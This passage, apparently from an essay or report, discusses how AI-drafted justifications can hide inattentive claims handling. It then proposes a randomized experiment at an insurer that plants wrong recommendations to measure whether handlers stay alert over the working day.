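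Suppose she writes her own reasons for the first 20 claims and has an AI draft the other 40. If each reason she writes has a 90% chance of being thoughtful, she will have given thought to about 18 claims, but a reader might rate all 60 reasons as good. The more the employer rewards good text, the stronger her incentive to use AI drafts. Software that offers a draft beside the empty field would make this easier.

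An AI-drafted reason can also make a wrong decision look better. If the AI has only the recommendation and the file to work from, it will usually find something to support the recommendation. Students did something similar when they accepted a flawed suggestion and justified it by repeating the benefits listed in the AI's output. An auditor who reads such a reason learns how the recommendation could be defended, which she could have found out without the claims handler's involvement.

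AI drafting isn't always harmful. Someone who writes slowly, or in her second language, may think carefully about a claim and then have an AI turn her notes into sentences. The draft then only saves her typing, though a reader couldn't tell from the text whether she had done the thinking first.

The nearest evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), in which people solved problems with or without AI help and later worked alone. Of those with access to the AI, 61% used it mainly to get answers directly. The declines in later performance and persistence were concentrated in this group, while people who used the AI for hints or not at all were less likely to give up on later problems. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been readier to give up anyway. The experiment also didn't involve reasons for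 decisions. The findings make it plausible that handing over the reasoning reduces the effort people make afterwards, but they don't show that this happens with claims handlers.

### A test with planted errors

An insurer could find out what happens over a real day by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is practical, but it gave each person only one planted error and didn't ask for reasons.

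The software should first shuffle the queue, so that afternoon claims are no simpler than morning ones. It should put two wrong recommendations among each handler's 60 claims, at random positions. Half of the students' suggestions were flawed, and errors that frequent give people good reason to stay alert, so the software should not plant many more than two. Some of the planted errors should be plain from the file, such as a date outside the policy period, and others should require judgement, because Krosnick's theory predicts that effort will drop first on the hard ones. Handlers should know that some claims are tests, but not which ones, and the insurer would have to correct those claims before paying them.

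The insurer would randomly assign each handler to one of four conditions for several weeks:

- a reason for every decision
- a reason for a random quarter of decisions
- a neutral note on every claim that takes as long to write as a reason, such as a summary of what the customer is asking for
- no writing at all

Comparison with the group that writes neutral notes would show whether writing reasons does anything beyond slowing people down. In the group that writes reasons for a quarter of decisions, the prompt should appear after the handler picks an answer and before she confirms it. If she can't predict which claims will bring a prompt, she may think harder about all of them. How often she catches planted errors in claims without a prompt would show whether she does.

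The main outcome should be the share of planted errors that handlers reject. The insurer should also measure how many sound recommendations they reject, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. Raters who don't know the time of day or the group should separately score the handlers' reasons, ideally on whether they mention the fact that makes a planted recommendation wrong. If handlers write shorter reasons but catch errors just as often, they have become practised. The insurer should stop relying on the written reasons if those stay good while handlers catch errors less often, because handlers may be pasting text or using an AI to draft it.

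Several weeks are needed partly because the errors are rare. With 25 handlers in each group and 20 working days, each group would face 1,000 planted errors, half of them in the first 30 decisions of the day. If handlers catch about half of the errors, a rough calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 9 percentage points in the share caught between the first and second halves of the day within a group. A difference between two groups in the size of that fall would have to be about 13 points to be detected with the same probability. An insurer that wanted to detect smaller effects would need more staff or more weeks.

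Several weeks of data would also help to separate tiredness, which should wear off overnight, from habituation. If error detection recovers every morning, breaks or shorter stints are worth trying. If it keeps falling from one week to the next, handlers may have decided that nobody reads their reasons. The insurer could check this by adding a week in which a random half of the handlers who write reasons for every decision attend a meeting about errors they had missed.

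With only 40 planted errors per handler, the detection results can't show when a particular handler stopped trying. Her 1,200 reasons could show this if she wrote them herself. Rating each reason would show whether a few handlers stopped trying abruptly or nearly all of them gradually put in less effort. The insurer would then know whether to talk to those few or change the working day for everyone.
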